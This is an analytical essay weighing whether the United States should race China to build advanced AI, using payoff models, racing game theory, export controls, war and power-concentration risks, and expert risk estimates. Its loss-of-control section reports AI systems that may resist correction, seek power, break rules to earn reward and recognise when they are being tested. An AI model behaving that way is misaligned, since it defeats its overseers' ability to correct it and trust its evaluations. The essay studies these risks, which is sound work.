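Chinese developers can learn from American ones by reading their papers, hiring their researchers or stealing their secrets. They can also use distillation, which means collecting a model's answers and using them to reproduce its abilities. The Decoder reports that, according to Anthropic, Chinese labs do this through thousands of fake accounts. An American company can make distillation harder but cannot prevent it entirely while it sells access to the model.

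How much distillation contributes to China's progress is uncertain. Goldstein and Salib (2025) note in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling one of its models but published no evidence. Chan suggested in testimony to Congress that distillation explains only part of China's progress.

Leakage reduces what racing can achieve. Suppose racing lets the United States reach a given level of AI six months sooner, but two-thirds of that gain leaks to China. China then reaches the same level four months sooner than it otherwise would have, so the American lead grows by only two months. The United States would still have taken all the risks of moving six months faster.

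### How much a longer lead is worth

Even a gain that does not leak may change the odds very little. Suppose the US lead is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 12 months, and racing adds three months to the expected lead. The next table shows how p changes. Its last column gives the largest increase in the probability of catastrophe that the United States should accept in return. That column uses the earlier figures for powerful AI and a hostile China (W = 0.81, C = 1, and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under restraint).

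| Expected lead before racing | p before | p after | Largest acceptable added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% | 4.3 points |
| 6 months | 69% | 77% | 3.3 points |
| 12 months | 84% | 89% | 2.0 points |
| 24 months | 97.7% | 98.8% | 0.4 points |

With a two-year lead, the United States would almost certainly win, so three more months would barely change its chances. Those months matter most when the countries are level. On these assumptions, raising p from 0.6 to 0.8, as in the worked example, takes about seven months of extra lead. If two-thirds of every gain leaked, American developers would have to arrive about 21 months sooner to add seven months to their lead.

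The result depends on how predictable the contest is. If the standard deviation were only three months, the same three-month gain would raise p from 50 to 84 per cent in a tied race, but would add only about 2 percentage points if the United States already led by six months. Someone who thinks the race is close and predictable therefore has good reason to value speed highly.

### The footrace argument

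Goldstein and Salib conclude nearly the opposite, that the United States should race less if China has caught up. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts at the 9.5-mile mark, with the opponent at mile zero, should run. But if both start level and can agree to cancel the race, they should, because a close race gives each runner a large chance of dying and canceling it leaves both as they were.

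Suppose winning the race is worth 1, losing 0 and cancelling 0.7. A runner with a 95 per cent chance of winning expects 0.95 from the race and should run, while one with a 50 per cent chance expects 0.5 and should prefer to cancel. This supports the view that a truce is more attractive when the runners are evenly matched.

The argument for slowing down at parity depends on a truce being available, which is why Goldstein and Salib add that cooperation must remain "a live possibility". If the opponent refuses a truce, a little extra speed is most likely to decide the result when the two sides are level, as the table shows. A government could therefore sensibly seek a truce with China because the race is close, and still push ahead hard if China turned it down.

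Their advice to a runner with a huge lead is also less convincing when applied to AI, because running a footrace does no harm. If sprinting had a 3 per cent chance of killing both runners, someone who was nearly certain to win by walking should walk. A country with a two-year lead in AI is in a similar position, and could use some of that lead to work on safety with little risk of losing.

Goldstein and Salib argue that AI races may have "momentum", which would give a country reason to race harder when it is ahead. A country whose AI is 5 per cent better might gain an extra 5 per cent of world output, while one whose AI is 10 per cent better might gain 20 per cent, so the second five points of advantage would add three times as much as the first. If the prize grows this way, a small lead is worth little, and extra speed is worth least near a tie.

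The disagreement is therefore about what determines the prize. If the prize goes to whoever comes first, speed matters most in a close race, but if its size depends on the winning margin, speed may matter more to a country that is already well ahead.

Acceleration would make the most difference if AI research were automated, because faster progress turns the same lead in months into a larger lead in capability. If AI progress became five times as fast once AI could do all the research, each extra month of lead at that point would equal five months of progress at the earlier rate.

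Rivals might also find it harder to copy the leader at that stage, because they cannot collect the outputs of a model that its developer uses only internally. They could still steal the model, but they would need chips to run it. Anthropic expects America's advantage in computing power to become more valuable, since companies with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods. That makes the period leading up to automated research the most important time to be ahead, but it also suggests that the United States may be likely to win without taking extra risks.

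### The price of safety in lead time

Restraint does little to weaken the US position if safety measures shorten its lead by only a few days. In November 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued that the safety rules then under discussion would barely affect the race. They mainly required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

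Alexander estimated that such tests would cost a company like OpenAI about $25 million a year, and expected its next major model to cost at least $25 billion to train. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the true cost about ten times higher, or 1 per cent of training costs. He allowed another 1 per cent for the rules that safety advocates might seek next, such as outside audits. An American model that could have been ten times as large as China's best would then be about 9.8 times as large. By his conversion of computing power into time, that is a loss of only three to six days.

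The estimate has weak points. Alexander measures the burden of rules as a share of computing power, but a rule that made companies wait two months for an audit would delay them two months however many chips they had. His figure for the American lead, one to two years, is also well above most of the gaps measured in 2026. Finally, his estimate assumes light rules. If there were ten rules that each reduced computing power by 10 per cent, a possibility he considers, the tenfold advantage would shrink to about 3.5 times, a loss of roughly 5 to 11 months.

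Some safety rules could lengthen the lead. Alexander points out that California's SB 53 makes large developers disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft. Devices that report a chip's location, which safety advocates want for monitoring agreements, would also make smuggling harder.

In late November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

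The estimate is so low because it assumes other research continues during the delay. Pretraining is only one source of progress, and researchers can use the time to improve their methods and prepare a better training run. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The figure would be much higher if the company stopped research too, so the estimate does not show that a six-week pause in all AI development would set the company back only three days.

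Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" compared with the gaps between American companies, which are rarely more than a few months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A company that releases its next model six weeks late may lose customers to its rivals even if the delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives.

Waiting periods slow development more. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help develop the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

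| Safety measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Rules that use 2 per cent of training costs | 3 to 6 days |
| Six-week delay to pretraining, with research continuing | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |

A 14-day wait slows a company more than a six-week delay to one training run because the wait applies repeatedly. Lifland assumes that companies observe it for every improvement to their models, an assumption he calls generous for the longer wait. Gould and Bostock (2026) get similar results for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, where a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the agreement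 is not independent confirmation.

Under the assumptions of the earlier table, losing three days of a six-month lead lowers the United States' probability of winning, p, by about 0.3 percentage points. Losing two months lowers p by about 6 points, from 69 to 63 per cent. With the same values for W and C, the two-month delay is worth accepting if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than about 2.5 points, while a reduction of about 0.1 points is enough to justify the three-day delay. These estimates assume that China does not slow down at all, although some of its progress depends on American work.

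### Slowing the rival instead

The United States can also lengthen its lead by slowing China down. Delaying China by three months raises p as much as a three-month American speed-up that does not leak, without requiring American developers to skip any tests. The main policy for slowing China is export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the export controls are really meant to limit China's progress in AI, and that people who focus on the chip industry miss this. By that standard, the controls can succeed even if they help Chinese chipmakers, as long as Chinese AI developers have less computing power in the years that matter.

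Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate that selling advanced chips directly to China would cut the American advantage in computing power from 10–30 times to about 2 times. By Alexander's conversion of computing power into time, a fall from 10 to 2 would shorten the American lead by 8 to 17 months, about 80 times as much as the safety rules would. The conversion probably overstates both losses, because the measured lead is shorter than it implies, but this doesn't change the ratio between them. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

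Tighter controls and action against distillation would also help. Anthropic thinks they could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company would benefit from both, but the measured gaps are consistent with its claim that China has stayed close partly by getting around existing restrictions.

The main objection is that controls push China to build its own chip industry. When Chinese companies cannot rely on Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which gives those suppliers money and experience. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a Huawei executive's claim that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions. In the same period, Nvidia said it had sold no H20 chips in China for a whole quarter.

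Chinese chips are improving. Huawei is on course to nearly double its output in 2026, from 800,000 chips in 2025. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that another Chinese company, Iluvatar CoreX, says its new chip beats the H200 on selected measures.

It is harder to show that the controls caused this. Anthropic points out that China began its major programmes to support domestic chipmaking years before the controls. Some of the recent growth also depended on foreign parts. Epoch AI says Huawei's leading chip of 2025 used processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of such parts in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

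Chinese chips also have weaker software, which Epoch AI describes as unstable and poorly documented in an analysis of Chinese hardware. Epoch expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them, which suggests that the export controls still hold them back.

The controls may therefore slow Chinese AI now but make China a stronger chipmaker later. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and Astral Codex Ten reports that China expects to need about ten years to catch up. If the decisive advances in AI come before 2030, the controls are likely to raise America's chance of winning. If the contest lasts well into the 2030s, China might no longer need American chips. That could cancel the benefit, and the United States would no longer be able to restrict China's supply.

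## How racing adds to the danger

The case for racing depends heavily on r₁ − r₀, how much racing raises the probability of catastrophe, and on C, how bad the catastrophe would be. Most of the argument concerns three dangers. Developers in a hurry may lose control of their AI, the race may lead to war between great powers, and the winning government, or a faction within it, may use its AI to seize unchecked power at home.

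### Haste and loss of control

Loss of control can begin with an ordinary fault in training. Developers reward an AI system for behaving well, but many different goals can produce the same good behaviour. Rendall and colleagues explain that a system may therefore seem reliable in training and act differently in use. Even without being hostile, a very capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to gather power and resist correction, because having more resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal. Early signs of the problem already exist. Some current systems knowingly break rules to earn a reward, and frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them, which makes good test results less reassuring.

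A developer with enough time can look for such faults, delay a release and try again. In a race, each month of testing increases the chance that the rival will finish first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing shortens the time for safety work at every level of capability. If racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of models stays at the frontier for half as long, so researchers have half as long to study it and use it as an assistant. Suppose they need eight months with each generation to make the next one safe. They finish with four months to spare if a new generation arrives once a year, but fall two months further behind with each generation if one arrives every six months.

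Racing also makes some safety work less useful. In a simple model that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, AI is safe as long as its capability stays below the highest level its developers know how to handle. Much safety research tests whether a system is getting close to that limit. These tests only help if developers are willing to stop when it does, and racing makes them less willing.

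Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, use a similar idea in a model of two competing firms. They think the model might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a steady pace, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the most capable AI has moved beyond the safe level. Suppose safety knowledge advances half as fast as AI does at full speed. A developer that races for a year beyond the safe level must then pause for a year while safety catches up, and some danger remains throughout the pause.

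Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs frontier models, so slowing AI also slows safety research. This is partly true, because researchers couldn't study how models behave when they recognise a test until models could recognise one. But if the most useful work is possible only in the last stage before AI becomes dangerous, the length of that stage matters most, and racing shortens it too. The argument better supports moving quickly through the early stages and slowly through the late ones, which is hard to do with a rival close behind.

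Many remedies also don't depend on better models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention keeping AGI away from dangerous people and reaching an agreement with China that makes war less likely. Passing laws and negotiating treaties take time, and better AI can speed up only parts of that work.

### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave the first formal account of how competition leads developers to cut corners. A journal published it in 2016. The model works as follows:

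1. There are n teams. Each has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

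When µ is large, skill mostly decides who wins, so a team gains less by cutting corners than when µ is small. Enmity corresponds to W, the winner's advantage. The model values a disaster at 0, the same as total defeat, which in effect sets C at 0.

For example, suppose the United States has a capability of 0.8, China has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.6. If the United States chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.3. To overtake it, China would have to cut its safety level to just under 0.2, which would give it a payoff of about 0.2. If China lets the United States win, its expected payoff is also 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4), so it has no reason to overtake.

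If the United States raised its safety level to 0.6, China could overtake it by setting its own just under 0.3. Overtaking would be worth about 0.3 to China, compared with 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for letting the United States win. The United States therefore stays at 0.5 and accepts a 50 per cent chance of disaster, even though it is clearly ahead.

The equilibrium safety level depends on what the teams know, and it can never exceed 1:

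- If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses s = µ ÷ (en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c ÷ (en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risks.
- If all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses s = Δ ÷ e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

The table gives the resulting probability of disaster for two teams.

| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
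|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity and a greater role for skill both reduce the danger, while adding teams usually increases it. In the first row, the risk with five teams is 80 per cent when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Ignorance is always safest in this model, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race.

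The model is more useful for showing which changes make a race safer. These percentages are not forecasts, because teams in the model trade safety for speed at a fixed rate and have no way to agree to stop.

A higher C also makes the race safer, because both countries are more careful when they fear a catastrophe more. If a disaster is worth −C instead of 0, the teams behave as they would with an enmity of W ÷ (1 + C). In a winner-takes-all contest, raising C from 0 to 1 has the same effect as halving enmity. When all capabilities are public and µ is 1, this lowers the risk from 67 to 42 per cent, which is still large.

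Real people also take risks when a rival does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a simplified race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

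Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and players who had fallen behind chose it more often than those ahead. The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analyses after their planned tests showed no effect, and the statistical evidence for the effect of falling behind was weaker. The setback affected only the player who took the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence of how people would treat a danger shared with a rival.

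### Spending a lead on safety

In the Armstrong model, a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful. Aschenbrenner argues for racing on the same grounds. According to Rendall and colleagues, he wants the United States to build a healthy lead so that it can "cash in" part of that lead for extra safety work during an intelligence explosion.

For this to work, the lead has to be long enough. If making the decisive system safe takes an extra year, a four-month lead covers only a third of that time. The United States also has to be willing to slow down when its AI is improving fastest. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would do so, because it has said it aims for global AI dominance but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

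They find another gap in Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to use its lead to oversee an international safety regime. China would first have to refrain from attacking while the United States developed superintelligence. The United States would then have to either intimidate China into accepting the regime or disarm China without unacceptable losses.

Another argument for racing is that a careless rival may be more dangerous than a hurried United States. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that the least cautious developer may determine what happens to everyone. They cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If one of these could build AGI soon, American restraint alone would not remove the danger.

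But staying ahead of a careless rival may not reduce the threat it poses. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a game-theoretic study of technology races, finds that a lagging country that is only moderately hostile or not very capable waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. Between bitter enemies, however, a larger gap leads to more risk. Racing far ahead is therefore safer against a moderately hostile China than against a very hostile one, although the case for winning is stronger against the very hostile one.

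The United States could also make a careless rival safer by sharing what it learns about AI safety. During the Cold War, it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor China would gain if the other lost control of superintelligence, so an American breakthrough in alignment would be worth sharing.

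### What rivals know about each other

In the Armstrong model, the country with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A country's chance of winning depends on its lead in score and on a number, m, called decisiveness. A lead of 0.3 gives it a 57 per cent chance of winning when m is 1 and a 95 per cent chance when m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly improves a country's chance of winning.

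Learning a rival's capability can increase or reduce the risk. Countries compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability, because the follower has little hope of winning and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. If they discover they are close, they cut safety sharply. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where enmity is 0.9, open information is safer than secrecy when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6.

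They illustrate this with two Cold War examples. In the missile gap, Khrushchev hoped to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. American officials couldn't check his claims, and by 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000 long-range missiles. In the space race, the Soviet Union openly proved its ability by launching Sputnik. The United States was close behind, rushed its own programme, and launched a satellite four months later.

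The atomic bomb shows the effect of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results openly. By 1942 it was much clearer how to build a bomb, and the United States spent heavily on the project. It later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which calculations had shown to be improbable. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, so they don't test it.

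Public benchmarks suggest that the United States and China are only months apart in AI. In the model, the effect of knowing this depends on how AI advances. If more computing power reliably produces better AI, the race is decisive and knowing how close they are may encourage both countries to cut corners. The same knowledge makes the race safer if success depends on unpredictable breakthroughs.

Fudenberg and Koh model a race in which each firm can slow down in response to the other, and they find a benefit of openness that does not appear in a one-time race. When firms hide their progress until they release a product, one of them can build a large lead before its rival notices, so each is more tempted to break a pattern of mutual restraint. Openness is therefore most useful to countries that are already willing to hold back.

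Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Each country then has less reason to be careful, because its rival's carelessness may ruin it anyway. Suppose neither country knows its own capability, enmity is 0.9, and both countries' precautions matter equally. Each then invests 45 per cent less in safety than it would if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless safety is already at its maximum. A race is therefore worse when both countries run dangerous experiments than when only the winner's final system is dangerous.

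### How a race could lead to war

The most direct path to war is a preventive attack. If American AI were about to become good enough to defeat China's nuclear deterrent, Chinese leaders might decide that their last chance to stop it was to destroy the data centres. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) suggests that China could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited. The paper cites a war game about advanced AI in which the players who were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

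Rendall and colleagues are less sure that this would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives, and a nuclear power seems unlikely to attack another over research that looks harmless. An attack might also fail to destroy the programme. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Some strategists hope to use the threat of sabotage to prevent a race.

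This is a problem for the plan to race ahead and use the lead to work on safety. A lead long enough for a careful slowdown may also convince China that it is about to lose. Katzke and Futerman think China might hold back if it still expected to win, but the race would then be so close that neither side had time to spare. The project would also be hard to keep secret, because satellites and spies could observe the data centres, energy use and movements of researchers. If spies could steal the AI itself, the American lead would be worth little.

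Restraint doesn't remove the danger of a preventive attack. If the United States slowed down and China came close to a decisive advantage, American leaders would have the same motive to strike. Restraint by both countries reduces the danger more reliably than American restraint alone.

War could also begin without any plan to stop AI, because leaders who feared that AI had found their submarines or mobile missiles might be quicker to launch in a crisis. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome a nuclear power's countermeasures. He may be right, but leaders who wrongly believed their weapons were vulnerable could still launch too soon.

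Governments might respond to this fear by handing more decisions to machines, as the Soviet Union did when its "dead hand" system automated part of a nuclear launch. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an experiment in which language models showed worrying tendencies to escalate towards nuclear war. They also point out that faster decisions leave leaders less time to telephone each other. Better AI might also make military decisions more reliable and could help countries monitor arms control agreements. A race makes these benefits less likely because it leaves less time for testing and negotiation.

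AI is also much harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side could overestimate its own position. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had disabled its systems. Taiwan is the most likely setting for such a mistake.

Even a small yearly risk matters. If racing raises the chance of a great-power nuclear war from 0.5 to 1 per cent a year for five years, the total risk rises from about 2.5 to 4.9 per cent. If the earlier example with powerful AI and a hostile China had left war out of its risks, those extra 2.4 percentage points would cancel most of the gain from racing, with C at 1.

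### How the winner could lose its freedom

A government that wanted to win quickly might put its best AI under the control of a few officials or one company and keep the work secret. Katzke and Futerman point out that AI strong enough to defeat foreign armies would also give those few people great power over everyone else in the country, making a coup more likely to succeed.

One protection would be an AI that refuses illegal orders, as a soldier should. Someone would have to decide which constitutional principles the system must put above its operators' instructions, and then find a way to make it follow those principles. This takes time and public debate, and a rushed, secret project has little of either. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a democracy could keep such power under control at all.

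A race between private companies spreads power more widely but brings other dangers. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare a government-led American race with lightly regulated competition like today's. They rate the government project as high risk for loss of control, war and harmful conditions that become permanent, such as a global dictatorship, but low risk for misuse, because it could stop dangerous models from spreading. They rate lightly regulated competition as high risk for loss of control and misuse, and medium risk for war and permanent harmful conditions. These ratings are the judgement of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours building the means to halt AI development worldwide.

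An American dictatorship would not necessarily ruin China, so the possibility of one is usually counted in the value of winning rather than in r. In the earlier example, racing gained 2.7 points when the American government had a 30 per cent chance of abusing its power under either policy. If restraint reduced that chance to 20 per cent, racing would lose about 0.6 points. A modest increase in the danger of tyranny can therefore make restraint the better choice, even if the risk of war and loss of control stays the same.

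### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that these dangers together make racing to superintelligence self-defeating. They start from two assumptions that supporters of racing usually make: that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their survival first. But if both are true, all three dangers become more serious.

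An American project can achieve what its supporters want only if it avoids war, loss of control and the concentration of power. If it has an 85 per cent chance of avoiding each, given that it has avoided the ones before, its chance of success is only about 61 per cent, before allowing for the possibility that China wins.

The argument is strongest if AI's military power grows very suddenly. Fast growth would make a decisive advantage more likely because rivals would have little time to catch up. It would also leave developers little time to find control methods that still work for much stronger systems. Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is more likely, and would do more harm, in a world where racing could bring military dominance, but they don't estimate how likely it is.

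The trap also requires that AI can overcome nuclear deterrence, that China foresees this, and that China cannot keep pace. If AI spreads gradually through the economy, as electricity did, other countries can adopt it too and keep their relative strength. That weakens the case for both an all-out race and a preventive attack.

Racing can therefore have a positive expected value when the advantage is partial. In both of the following cases, h stays at 0.9, C at 1 and the win probabilities at 0.6 and 0.8. If AI would probably bring full dominance (d = 0.9) and racing raises r from 10 to 20 per cent, the expected value of racing is −0.038. If AI is less likely to bring lasting power (d = 0.4) and racing raises r only from 4 to 6 per cent, it is +0.031. Someone who expects a limited advantage and limited danger can reject the Manhattan Trap and still favour racing.

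"Self-defeating" is also too strong, because the argument shows that the prize and the danger tend to increase together, but not that the danger always outweighs the prize. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government concerned only with national survival considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control of superintelligence. It would build superintelligence despite a 10 per cent chance of losing control, because holding back would leave a 20 per cent chance that China built it instead. They conclude that the United States and China should agree not to build it, which is better only if each can be confident that the other will keep the agreement.

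### Expert estimates of the risk

In a 2023 survey reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent because some gave very high figures. Answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

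Other groups disagree as widely. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the estimates of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, differ about tenfold. The estimates from the study's 241 language models were closer together, with a median of 10 per cent and the middle 90 per cent between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. This agreement is weak evidence about the true risk, because the models were trained on much of the same text.

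Some well-known people give estimates above the researchers' median. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Amodei estimated a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something would go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

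None of these figures measures r₁ − r₀. The researchers estimated the risk from AI as they expected it to develop, and many may have assumed that companies and countries would race. The survey question also left out wars and other disasters that fall short of extinction or permanent loss of power.

Whether racing is the better policy could depend on whether a government uses the median or the mean estimate of risk. Suppose racing multiplies the risk of catastrophe by 1.5, W is 0.81, C is 1, and the win probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8. If the risk under restraint is 5 per cent, the median, racing raises it to 7.5 per cent and is the better policy by 0.108. If the risk under restraint is 16.2 per cent, the mean, racing raises it to 24.3 per cent and is the worse policy by 0.013. A government that gave every researcher's answer equal weight would use the mean, but the mean depends heavily on a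 minority with extreme views.

The separate dangers also add up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse, preventive war, a series of disruptions that slowly breaks society down, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their owners want. If these risks were independent and each had a 3 per cent chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 14 per cent. If racing raised each to 5 per cent, that chance would be about 23 per cent. The real risks are not fully independent. For example, evidence that AI is easy to control would make takeover less likely but could make misuse more likely.

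### Why people disagree about C

People who accept the same value of r can still disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be compared with defeat. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies that defeat is at least as bad as death, which puts C at 0 or below. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when discussing whether an atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. According to Katzke and Futerman, he said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind.

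A government that cares only about its own survival might treat conquest and human extinction as equally bad, since the state would end in both. Its citizens might consider extinction worse, because most of them would survive a conquest. Suppose life after an American victory is worth 100, life after total defeat 20, and extinction 0. The drop from victory to defeat is 80, and the drop from defeat to extinction is 20, so C is 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. If life after defeat were worth 80, C would be 4.

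Counting future generations also raises C if people could recover from defeat. With the first set of values counted over ten generations, C is still 0.25 if defeat lasts for all ten. But if the country regains its freedom after one generation, victory is worth 1,000 in total and defeat is worth 920. Defeat is then 920 above extinction and only 80 below victory, so C is 11.5.

In the earlier example with powerful AI and a hostile China, racing stopped being the better policy when C rose above 2.1. Two people who agree that racing adds 5 percentage points of risk could therefore disagree about whether to race, because one expects Chinese dominance to last forever and the other expects it to end.

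## When each side's choice depends on the other's

Most of the calculations so far have compared American policies while holding China's behaviour fixed. But Chinese leaders face a similar choice, and their decision depends partly on what they expect the United States to do. Game theory is used to analyse such decisions, in which one player's best choice can depend on another's.

Researchers who apply game theory to AI disagree mainly about which game the two countries are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so each would break an agreement even if it trusted the other to keep it. In a trust game, each prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races, so an agreement can last as long as each expects the other to keep it.

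### RAND's model of a single choice

Abraham and colleagues wrote a model that can produce either game. Two identical countries each choose, once and at the same time, between ordinary development and racing. Exactly one of them will build AGI. Besides the payoffs A and B described earlier, for building AGI first and for adopting it second, the result depends on two numbers:

- c is the cost that both countries bear if either one races, for example from loss of control, misuse or war.
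- x is the chance that a country that holds back still comes first when its rival races. It is less than one half.

The cost c is an expected cost that combines two terms from the earlier formula, the added probability of catastrophe and the cost of catastrophe (C). If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of coming first.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. If both countries hold back, each gets 10 or 2 with equal probability, for an average of 6. If the United States races alone, it has a 70 per cent chance of coming first, so it gets an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, minus c. The table shows the American payoff in each case.

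| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 6 | 4.4 − c |
| **United States races** | 7.6 − c | 6 − c |

If China holds back, racing brings the United States an extra 1.6 and costs it c, so the dividing line is c = 1.6. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when:

**(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c**

The left side is the increase in the chance of coming first, multiplied by the prize. When this product is smaller than c, the game is a trust game.

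With c at 1, racing gives the United States 6.6 instead of 6 if China holds back, and 5 instead of 3.4 if China races. China's payoffs are the same, so both race and get 5, although both would get 6 if they held back. With c at 3, racing alone gives the United States 4.6 instead of 6, so mutual restraint is stable because neither country has a reason to break it. But mutual racing is stable too, because if China races, the United States gets 3 by racing and 1.4 by holding back.

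These numbers also show how the one-sided calculation can mislead. With c at 1, racing comes out ahead by 0.6 if we assume that China holds back and by 1.6 if we assume that it races. But if China would copy whatever the United States did, the United States would get 6 by holding back and 5 by racing, so racing would lose it 1.

The dividing line falls if acceleration does little to change who wins. Raising x from 0.3 to 0.45, for example, lowers the line from 1.6 to 0.4. The line also falls if the second country gains nearly as much as the first. Raising B from 2 to 8 while x stays at 0.3 lowers it to 0.4 as well. Evidence that leads don't last, or that followers benefit from the leader's work, is therefore also evidence that the two countries are in a trust game.

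But both countries have to see the danger. If the United States estimates c at 3 and China estimates it at 1, China will race whatever the United States does, and the best American reply is to race too. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks the same way, but acknowledge that different views could change the game.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the opposing view that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, because governments value relative capability above absolute safety. It measures a country's security by its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any country that slows down alone loses security. It argues that governments see defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a more distant one. Some governments may well think this way, but the measure has no term for catastrophe, so no level of danger could make restraint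 the better choice. RAND's model includes that danger as c, and a large enough c turns the same rivalry into a trust game.

### What a second racer adds

In RAND's model, racing is always the best reply to a racing rival, however large c is, because Abraham and colleagues assume that one racer is enough to impose the full cost on both countries. Once China is racing, the United States adds no danger by joining in, and it gains 1.6.

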